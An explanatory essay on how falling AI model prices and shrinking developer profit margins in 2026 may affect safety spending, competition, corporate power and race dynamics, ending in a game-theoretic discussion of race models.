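# How Shrinking Profit Margins Affect the Safety of Frontier AI Development

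## How AI developers make money and how falling prices cut their margins

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else, while Google and Meta also have older, very profitable businesses. All of them spend heavily on computing power to train models and then run them for customers. In 2026 the price of using these models fell steeply. Developers undercut one another and also faced competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

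A developer's profit margin is the share of revenue it keeps after paying its costs. Writers on AI safety disagree about how shrinking margins affect safety. Some fear that a developer with little profit will test its models less and release them sooner. Others think large profits are more dangerous, because they give a few companies power and give everyone else a reason to race to catch up.

### What a developer sells and what it pays for

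The basic unit of sale is the token, a short piece of text, often only part of a word. Business customers pay per million tokens, and pay more for the text the model produces than for the text they send in. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists the company's prices in autumn 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells for quick and cheap work, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while the more powerful Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Subscriptions cost individuals $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. By Sacra's count, usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%. OpenAI also earns money from advertising, which it began to show in ChatGPT in February 2026 (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

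Agents, programs in which a model works through a long task on its own, can multiply usage without adding any users. An agent repairing software calls the model many times as it opens files, edits them and runs tests. At each step, it sends the model the whole conversation up to that point. AI developers store this repeated text and charge a much lower rate for it, called the cache-read price.

Every request to a model runs on specialized chips, so the cost of computation rises and falls with sales. The cost per token depends on the model's size, how busy the operator keeps its chips, how much earlier work the system can reuse, and the terms on which the developer rents its machines. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year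 contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Before a developer can sell a model, it has to pay for the long training run that produces it, the many smaller experiments that lead up to that run, the attempts that fail, and the researchers who do the work. These costs are the same whether the model sells well or badly. The developer also has to spend again soon on a new model, because customers leave a developer whose models fall behind.

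Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research. A company can have a healthy gross margin and a poor operating margin. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the financial data company PitchBook estimated in *Anthropic* (2026) that the developer's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Its operating margin for the same quarter was 8% (Lorica, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The published accounts do not confirm or refute the 44% estimate, because Anthropic reports its spending on computing power and infrastructure as one sum that covers both training and serving. Sacra warns that gross margin cannot be calculated from that sum. OpenAI's operating margin is far below zero, and Landymore reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

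The distinction matters for safety because a developer pays its safety researchers from gross profit or, if that is too small, from investors' money.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells 100 units of usage at a price of 1 each, pays 0.4 to serve each unit, and spends 50 on training, research and everything else. Revenue is 100 and serving costs are 40, so gross profit is 60, a gross margin of 60%. Subtracting the other 50 leaves an operating profit of 10.

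A rival then forces the developer to cut its price by 30%. Each unit now brings in 0.7 and still costs 0.4 to serve, so gross profit per unit halves from 0.6 to 0.3. If sales do not grow, total gross profit drops to 30 and the developer makes an operating loss of 20. To get back to a gross profit of 60, it has to sell 200 units, twice as many as before. But if the cost of serving each unit also halves, to 0.2, gross profit per unit is 0.5 and 120 units are enough.

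| Case | Price | Serving cost per unit | Units sold | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 |
| Price cut, same sales | 0.70 | 0.40 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 43% | −20 |
| Price cut, sales doubled | 0.70 | 0.40 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 43% | 10 |
| Price cut, serving cost halved | 0.70 | 0.20 | 120 | 84 | 60 | 71% | 10 |

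If the price goes from p to p′ and the serving cost from c to c′, unit sales must grow by a factor of (p − c) / (p′ − c′) to keep gross profit the same. As the new price approaches the new serving cost, this factor rises without limit, and no realistic growth in sales can make up the difference.

Prices can therefore fall without reducing margins. In the last row of the table, the customer pays 30% less than at the start, yet the developer's gross margin has risen from 60% to 71%. Margin compression occurs only when prices fall proportionally faster than serving costs. Here, that would happen if the serving cost stayed above 0.28, which is 30% below its starting level. At exactly 0.28, the gross margin is still 60%, but each unit contributes 0.42 instead of 0.6, so the developer needs about 143 sales to cover the same research bill.

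Margins can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15% between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes most of the decline to expensive short-term computing power. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million in a quarter with $17 billion in revenue.

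### The price cuts of June to October 2026

Prices fell most at the cheap end of the market. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model for high-volume work, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On July 30 it cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, came out on September 22 at $0.10 and $0.50. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5 in July. The programmer Max Woolf, who collected these dates and prices in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), found no sign that either company had lowered the quality of its models to pay for the cuts.

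The headline prices of the most expensive models changed less. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both appeared in early September at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic cut the cache-read price of Fable 5.1 by 75%. Woolf estimates that this makes the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents, assuming cached text accounts for nearly all of their bill. This estimate is probably too high for the average customer. The same assumption would make Opus 5.5 almost 60% cheaper to run than Opus 5, whereas Anthropic estimates 40%.

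List prices can also understate the cost of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they use to finish one. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices.

OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to lower serving costs. Its engineers had used another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips, which lowered the full cost of serving by 20%. They had also used it to run experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, these two gains fall well short of an 80% reduction. OpenAI also credited better routing of requests and handling of long conversations, but did not quantify either.

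Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to competition from cheap Chinese open-weight models, which had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its V4 Flash model at $0.14 and $0.28. Woolf observes that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price tends to settle near the cost of serving it, and a developer with a comparable private model cannot charge much more. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can set the price this way without winning much of the market.

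In June, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win back business customers from Anthropic, and wanted to do so before Anthropic cut its own prices. Customers can change supplier easily, and in many coding tools a programmer can switch models with a single setting. Economists call it commoditization when rival products become interchangeable and have to compete on price. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported signs of this in July, when Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive low-priced models within eight days.

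These explanations are compatible. Cheaper serving explains how developers could afford to charge less, but not why they passed the savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. Pressure from rivals is the more likely reason for that.

Sources disagree about how much this pressure reduces margins on the most capable models. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, says in *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) that the price war is eroding both companies' ability to profit. But SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B* credits Anthropic with pricing power and superior margins.

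### The four costs of safety effort

Safety effort is the staff, computing power, time and sales that a developer gives up for safety. Falling margins do not affect all of these in the same way.

Safety staff test models before release, study how they work inside, build safeguards and investigate misuse. Forlini and Nolan report that before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the model through what it called its most rigorous alignment testing to date, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that outside groups also evaluated it. According to Patience, Anthropic has also begun to place outside evaluators inside the company with access to its internal systems. Employees have to work with these evaluators. Salaries do not vary with sales. If the developer in the worked example spends 5 of its 50 on safety staff, their salaries take a twelfth of its gross profit before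 the price cut and, if sales stay flat, a sixth afterwards.

Some computing power goes into research and testing, on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers, and counts as a research expense. Some runs safeguards while customers use the model, which adds to the cost of serving them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes one such safeguard in Opus 5: Anthropic runs a small detector, called a probe, over the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious requests on for further checking. Exchanges that look like a cybersecurity risk go to an older model. If checks of this kind cost 0.02 per unit, they use up a thirtieth of the original gross profit on each unit and a fifteenth of what remains after a 30% price cut.

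Safety work takes time when a developer holds back a model it could already sell until it judges the model safe enough. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay releases, according to Sacra's summary. The developer forgoes the profit it would have made during the delay, and it may fall behind a rival that did not wait.

Refused sales, the customers and uses that a developer turns away, can add up to a lot of money. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though some of those breaches may have had nothing to do with safety.

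Thin margins make safety staff and constant checks harder to pay for, but they lower the immediate cost of refusing or delaying sales. When the developer in the example turns away a customer, it gives up 0.6 of gross profit per unit at the original price and only 0.3 after the price cut. A month's delay also costs less, if customers come back when the model is ready. But a company that is already losing money may try harder to keep the smaller profit than it once did to keep the larger one.

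## The case that thin margins make AI less safe

When a price war halves a developer's gross profit, the company has to save money somewhere, and it can often cut safety effort without its customers noticing. The argument that thin margins make AI less safe starts from this worry. In full, it has four premises:

1. Safety effort is largely voluntary.
2. Developers pay for it out of surplus, the money left once they have covered what they need to stay in business.
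3. The closer a developer's rivals are, the more it costs to hold a model back for a month.
4. Customers who move to cheaper models reward developers that spend less on safety.

If all four premises are true, falling prices push careful developers towards the standards of the least careful ones. But the premises come from different people, several of whom were making a point about something other than margins.

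### Safety effort is largely voluntary

This premise applies to staff, computing power, time and revenue, since developers mostly decide for themselves how much of each to give up for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most efforts of this kind were still voluntary in February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

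Voluntary safety efforts may well be inadequate, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. If someone uses a model to make a sexual image of another person without consent, the developer and its customer may lose nothing from the harm to the victim. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace.

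People can accept all this and still see no reason to protect profits. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) writes that AI companies "will not self-regulate" and concludes that governments should stop frontier development by law. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks stopping frontier development would not require banning those models.

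### Developers pay for safety out of surplus

This argument concerns the money developers spend on staff and computing power for safety work. A developer can spend freely on these only while it has profit slack, meaning profit or cash it could lose without endangering its survival or its next model. Once the slack is gone, research that might prevent an accident in three years competes for money with the training run needed to keep customers next spring.

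Anthropic comes close to stating this premise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have, calls commercial success "central to our mission". It says this success allows Anthropic to do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. This reasoning rests on a bet that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

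Anthropic's earlier reasoning was more about access to models than about money. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers had to work at the frontier. It does not say that sales would pay for the research. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Revenue matters to the argument because a company that wants to keep studying frontier models has to pay to build them.

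The need to earn that money can itself make a developer less careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". A company that relies on sales to fund its safety research has a reason to release models it might otherwise hold back.

The premise also assumes that the developer wants to spend its surplus on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference as a danger separate from the pressure of a race: some companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. Such a company would not spend extra profit on safety. The argument therefore applies only to developers that would be careful if they could afford it.

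### Closer rivals make delay more expensive

A developer that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to "less-cautious competitors", as Bengio and colleagues put it. They were describing competition in general, not margins or open-weight models in particular. Grey and Segerie also warn that a race pressures developers to release systems before testing them adequately, and Anthropic expressed the same fear in 2023.

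Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in June that a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. Then rivals catch up and "margins compress", so every week of delay uses up part of that short period. Ball was objecting to US government limits on access to the newest models, not arguing that profits pay for safety. He also has an interest in the matter because OpenAI hired him as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, published in June.

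Suppose a model costs 150 to train and earns a gross profit of 60 a month until a rival catches up, and almost nothing after that. If the rival is six months behind, the developer can delay release by three and a half months and still recover the training cost, but if the rival is three months behind, it can delay by only two weeks.

Now suppose a price cut halves the gross profit to 30 a month. With a lead of six months, the developer can afford to wait one month. With a lead of three months, it loses money even if it releases the model at once. In general, the longest delay it can afford is

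L − F / g

where L is its lead time, the number of months by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, F is the training cost and g is the monthly gross profit.

In this example, a month of delay costs the developer 60 no matter how close the rival is, and only 30 after the price cut. The closer rival and the lower price reduce how much the developer can afford to give up. For a month of delay to become more expensive, as assumed, the developer would also have to lose something lasting, such as customers who switch to the rival during the delay and never come back.

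Some people who worry about this pressure want developers to slow down together, which is known as pacing. In July 2026 Anthropic joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies in a petition asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will keep its outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will take the further steps only if the whole industry does.

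### Cheaper models reward developers that spend less on safety

The last premise is that checking requests and refusing some of them puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. If serving a unit of usage costs 0.40 and safety checks add 0.02, a rival that skips the checks can undercut the careful developer by about 5% when both sell at cost. Refusals may do more damage than the price difference, because a customer tired of them can take all its business elsewhere, including the harmless requests that make up most of it. The harm from a careless model often falls on someone else, so the customer has little reason to pay extra for a careful one.

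Open-weight models are the extreme case. In *Our position on open-weights models*, a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that it is very difficult to build lasting safeguards into such models or to monitor their use, and that a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Someone who downloads one can run it without paying for any checks.

Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not they release the weights. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He does not argue that open-weight models take revenue away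 from careful companies, and his case against the dangerous ones does not depend on Anthropic's margins.

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) addresses the economics more directly. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy, and Artzi asks who will pay for it. Some open-weight developers may save money through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, they are relying on work that the closed companies paid for, and could charge less without being any more efficient. Artzi considers the cost of training as a whole and does not discuss safety budgets.

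### Which premises the argument can lose

The other three claims depend on the claim that safety effort is voluntary. Suppose a law required every developer to run the same tests and keep the same safeguards, and regulators enforced it. A company with thin margins would have to cut spending elsewhere, and its rivals would face the same costs and delays. The argument would then apply only to safety work beyond the legal minimum.

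Any one of the other premises can be false even if the rest are true. If investors will fund safety research at a company that makes no profit, falling margins do not threaten the research's staff or computing power. The company may still rush its releases to stay ahead, but that is an argument against close competition, and it would apply equally to two very profitable developers that were closely matched.

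If developers slow down together, or customers are willing to wait for a late model, developers can afford to delay releases, but their safety budgets remain strained. If customers stay with careful developers even when cheaper models are available, those developers can keep refusing business and checking requests, though they may still feel pressed for time. Axios reported in July that business customers kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions. Those customers may have been paying for better models rather than more careful ones.

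### The charge of self-interest

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they gain if governments come to see cheap open rivals as dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 22, 2026) reported that both companies were warning US policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics. Artzi finds the companies' opposition easy to explain, since open models probably undermine their very high valuations.

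Within a week, OpenAI also joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies in signing a letter that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejected the accusation that the company was trying to shield its business from competition. In a statement for Anthropic, he wrote that barring US businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies but would not stop criminals or terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He did call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation on national security grounds, but this would also hold back some of the cheap rivals that put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

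The companies that signed the letter have interests too. They argue in it that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them weakens competition (Microsoft, 2026). Artzi observes that Nvidia does well when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face makes money from a platform for sharing models. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits to being one of them.

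Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in its outcome. That is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false. Artzi accepts that the safety and security reasons for caution about open models "are not invalid", and suggests that a few large, stable companies may be easier to regulate and hold liable when something goes wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, even though restricting access may favour large AI companies.

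Both of these judgements are about misuse, so they don't support the argument about margins. Bengio and colleagues give that argument better independent support in what they wrote about delay and market share, since most of them work at universities and research institutes.

The charge of self-interest is stronger when applied to how much profit a careful developer needs. The four premises imply that it needs some surplus, but they don't establish how much or guarantee that the company will spend it on safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Even after the price cut, the developer in the worked example could pay its safety staff six times over. If it lets some of them go, it is choosing to keep something else instead, such as its next training run.

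## The case that thin margins limit corporate power and slow the race

A developer whose profits shrink may have to postpone its next training run or make it smaller. Some people who worry about AI would welcome that, because they see large profits as a danger in themselves. They argue that monopoly rents (profits above what a competitive market would allow) give a few companies money, political influence and control over who may use a technology that everyone may come to need, whereas competition returns the gains to users. They also argue that if investors expect smaller profits, they will pay for fewer and smaller training runs, so AI will advance more slowly and society will have longer to prepare.

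One can accept either argument without the other, but Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, accepts both. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he responds to the open-weight model that Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. He argues that strong open models cut closed developers' margins, which delays the most transformative systems and leaves power less concentrated. He calls the result "a net good for society".

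### How profits turn into power

Suppose the developer in the worked example sells 100 units, each worth 3 to the customer. At a price of 1, customers gain 200 and the developer makes a gross profit of 60. With no rivals, it could charge almost 3, making a gross profit of nearly 260 and leaving customers with almost nothing. At the reduced price of 0.7, customers gain 230 and the developer makes 30. As long as sales stay the same, the total is 260, and competition determines how it is split. The programmer Martin Alderson would pay ten times today's prices without hesitating. He warns in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that a few companies without open-weight rivals could take the difference.

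*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how such profits could become political power. Rich AI companies can spend them on lobbying, political patronage and persuading the public. If AI puts so many people out of work that income tax revenue collapses, governments will depend on taxing these companies, which will then have a say in what the state pays for. A company can also deny its best models to people it dislikes, or give them a weakened version and leave them struggling to prove it. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, is exploring a worst case, and he expects cheap AI to reduce these risks without removing them.

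Antimonopoly scholars made similar points before the price war. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a few AI companies could gain outsized influence over politics and the information people see. After DeepSeek shook the industry in early 2025, Sitaraman added in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that powerful companies may try to block regulation and redistribution that the public wants. If safety effort is largely voluntary, the obvious remedy is a law requiring it, which a rich enough company might be able to block.

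An AI company can control who uses its models without earning high profits. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) argues for a legal ban on this kind of discrimination. Open weights also protect customers, since nobody can withdraw a model that a customer runs on its own machines. Amodei considers this a drawback when the model is dangerous.

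Many businesses have also made the argument about corporate power. Microsoft's July letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared" and that open weights protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reported similar fears among entrepreneurs and investors, who opposed a ban on Chinese models because they thought it would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power.

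But thin margins do not necessarily mean small companies. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1% as profit. Each would still earn $100 billion a year and be immensely powerful, because so much of the economy would run on their models. Profits may also move to other parts of the industry. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, predicted that if models became interchangeable, more of the value would go to the makers of chips and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman consider the chip and cloud computing markets highly concentrated already, and call open-source development only an "imperfect substitute" for other competition.

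### Contestability and the comparison with generic drugs

A cheap rival can hold prices down even if few customers switch to it. Economists call a market contestable when a newcomer could enter quickly, win customers from a company that overcharges, and leave without losing its investment. The established company then keeps its prices low to avoid attracting rivals. Alderson applies this idea to AI, arguing that if the leading developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would move to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work.

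Contestability theory strictly requires that a newcomer can recover nearly all its money if it leaves the market. Alderson concedes that the opposite is true of training a frontier model, where the money is gone once the run is over. But a company that only hosts open models doesn't pay for training, so the theory describes the market for existing open models quite well, although somebody still has to pay to train the next one.

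Alderson worries that this supply could run out, because Meta had stopped releasing its newest models and Alibaba was keeping some of its own private. By July 2026 the trend had partly reversed. Interconnects reports that Alibaba had promised to release the weights of a very large new model, and that China's president, Xi Jinping, had publicly committed the country to open-source AI.

The threat of switching also has to be credible. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research that found closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, which means they earned about six times as much per unit of usage as open ones. Some of this difference may reflect better quality. Tom Wheeler, who wrote the piece, attributes closed models' dominance to lock-in, because changing models is costly and risky once a business has built its software around one.

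Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, the cheap equivalents that other manufacturers can sell once the original's patent expires. The original maker then cuts its price towards the generic's and concentrates on newer treatments, for which it can still charge more. Similarly, an open model could force down the price of everything it does well and leave developers to earn their profits from what only the newest models can do.

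The comparison with generic drugs works better for small or older models than for the strongest ones. Alderson says hosted open models generally cost less than a tenth as much per token as frontier models. But Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*. That was only 40% less than Anthropic charged for Opus 5 that month. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that even when the weights are free, someone has to pay to serve the model. Kimi K3 was also a different model from the best closed ones and trailed them by several months, whereas a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original.

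### How lower returns could slow development

Dean Ball of OpenAI made the best-known statement of the slowdown argument, though he dislikes its conclusion. On July 17, 2026, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further spending on AI infrastructure. Lambert agrees and describes two ways this could happen. Developers have less profit to put into future models, and investors provide less new money because they now think the companies will be worth less in the long run. He does not expect either effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

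*How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the incentive for a company with the only closed model on the market. Customers can use the best open model for free, so they will pay only for the closed model's extra value. Suppose the closed model is worth 6 a month to each customer and the open model 4. The company can charge 2 a month, or 24 over a year. If it trains a better model worth 10, it can charge 6 a month and earn 72 over a year, a gain of 48. If the open model were worth 5 instead of 4, the company would earn less with either model, but it would still gain 48 by upgrading.

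The result changes if the company expects an open model better than its current one. Suppose an open model worth 8 will appear after six months. Without the upgrade, the company earns 12 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. With it, the company earns 36 and then 12, so the gain falls to 36. If the training run costs 40 per customer, the company would have gone ahead before but now has no reason to. In general, the gain per customer is

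k(f(z) − f(y)) + (m − k)(f(z) − f(x′))

where f is the monthly value of a model to a customer, y is the company's current model, z is the upgrade, x′ is the coming open model, m is the number of months the company plans for, and k is the number of months before the open model arrives.

The LessWrong model helps answer an objection that Stout (2026) raises in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Stout argues that Ball's position is inconsistent, because if customers will pay for frontier capabilities, free substitutes are little threat to the investment behind them. In the model, customers do pay for the better product, but a strong open follower drives the price down before the company can recover its costs. Stout also points out that companies kept investing in software despite Linux, a free operating system, and made their money from what was built on it, including Android and much of cloud computing.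 AI developers might likewise fund new models with profits from other products.

Readers of the LessWrong post raised further doubts. Founders tend to be so sure of success that poor prospects may take a long time to discourage them, and a good open model pushes them to stay ahead. The comparison with generic drugs supports this, since drug companies respond to generics by concentrating on new treatments. Another reader thought open models might draw governments into the race. A government that had stopped trying to catch up might start again once its researchers could learn from a strong open model, and it would care more about national security than profit. Ball thinks a world dominated by open models could end with the state paying for AI. In that case, low profits would not necessarily slow development.

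Those who welcome competition disagree about whether it slows innovation. Sitaraman considers competition one of the main drivers of long-term innovation. Goldstein and Salib think some market power can encourage companies to innovate, so they oppose antimonopoly regulation of the AI industry for now. On their view, lower profits could slow progress, which they consider a loss but Lambert considers a gain.

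### Wider use and slower progress

Cheap models give more people access to AI, while lower returns are supposed to slow its development. Anyone who makes both arguments has to explain why wider access does not cancel out the benefit of the delay.

One answer is to separate the use of existing models from progress at the frontier. Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball made this distinction when readers challenged his post. He said that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones but slow the development of more capable systems. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration.

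For safety, the separation works best against dangers from models that nobody has built yet, such as systems too capable for people to control, and less well against cyberattacks and other misuse of existing models. Kannegieter points out that a developer's safeguards protect people only if users run that developer's models. When customers can easily switch, the developer is less able to exploit them, but also less able to stop dangerous uses.

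The two kinds of progress also affect each other. Mowshowitz notes that an open release lets other developers build on it and helps them catch up with the frontier. He thinks the loss of profit would probably matter more if, for example, governments required all frontier models to be open.

Lambert responds in part that the economic effects should arrive gradually, because businesses will take a long time to build their own specialized tools from open models. He also thinks that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, would have caused little harm if it had been open in July 2026, but he doesn't expect the same of later models. He therefore wants the best models to stay closed for several months before comparable open ones appear, so that people can prepare.

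But those months are also when closed developers can charge the most. Lambert estimated in July that the gap between closed and open models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5, while Mowshowitz thought it was probably about six months. If the gap shrinks, society has less time to prepare, but the leading companies also earn less and have less reason to train the next model.

Lambert could avoid this trade-off if closed developers competed mainly with one another. Their competition could lower prices while open models stayed well behind. Customers could still choose among suppliers, although they could not run the best models on their own machines. But closely matched developers also have the most to lose by delaying a release.

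## What economic models of the AI race predict when profits fall

Economists use game theory to study how competitors behave in a race. They specify each competitor's goals and options, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice. Several such models describe companies racing to build very powerful AI. Falling profit margins could change three things in these models, although none of the models includes margins themselves.

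A price war can change three factors in economic models of the AI race: resources, meaning the money and computing power each developer can spend; the prize, meaning the future profit a developer expects from reaching a decisive level of capability first; and the number of close rivals. A price war reduces what developers earn now and may also reduce what the winner can expect to earn later. If cheap open models help other companies catch up, it also adds rivals. In most of these models, a smaller prize makes the race safer and extra rivals make it more dangerous, while a loss of resources can make it safer or more dangerous.

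### The original model of the race

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

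A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

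s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is larger than en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If e falls to 0.5, it drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

In this model, falling profits would lower e, which measures how much teams mind losing, if teams want to win for the money. But some teams may have other reasons. A developer that fears an authoritarian government will win the race minds losing just as much when profits fall.

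The model also covers the case where every team knows every other team's capability, which is closer to the AI industry, where developers publish their test scores. The leading team then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 when e = 1 and 0.6 when e = 0.5, so the leader chooses more safety when its lead is larger or the stake is smaller. Overall, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 67%, compared with 50% when no team knows any team's capability.

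Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when µ = 5, where capability matters far more than cutting corners.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions only slow a team down. Teams have no budgets, so the model cannot address the concern that developers will run out of money for safety.

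### Why more money can make a race safer or more dangerous

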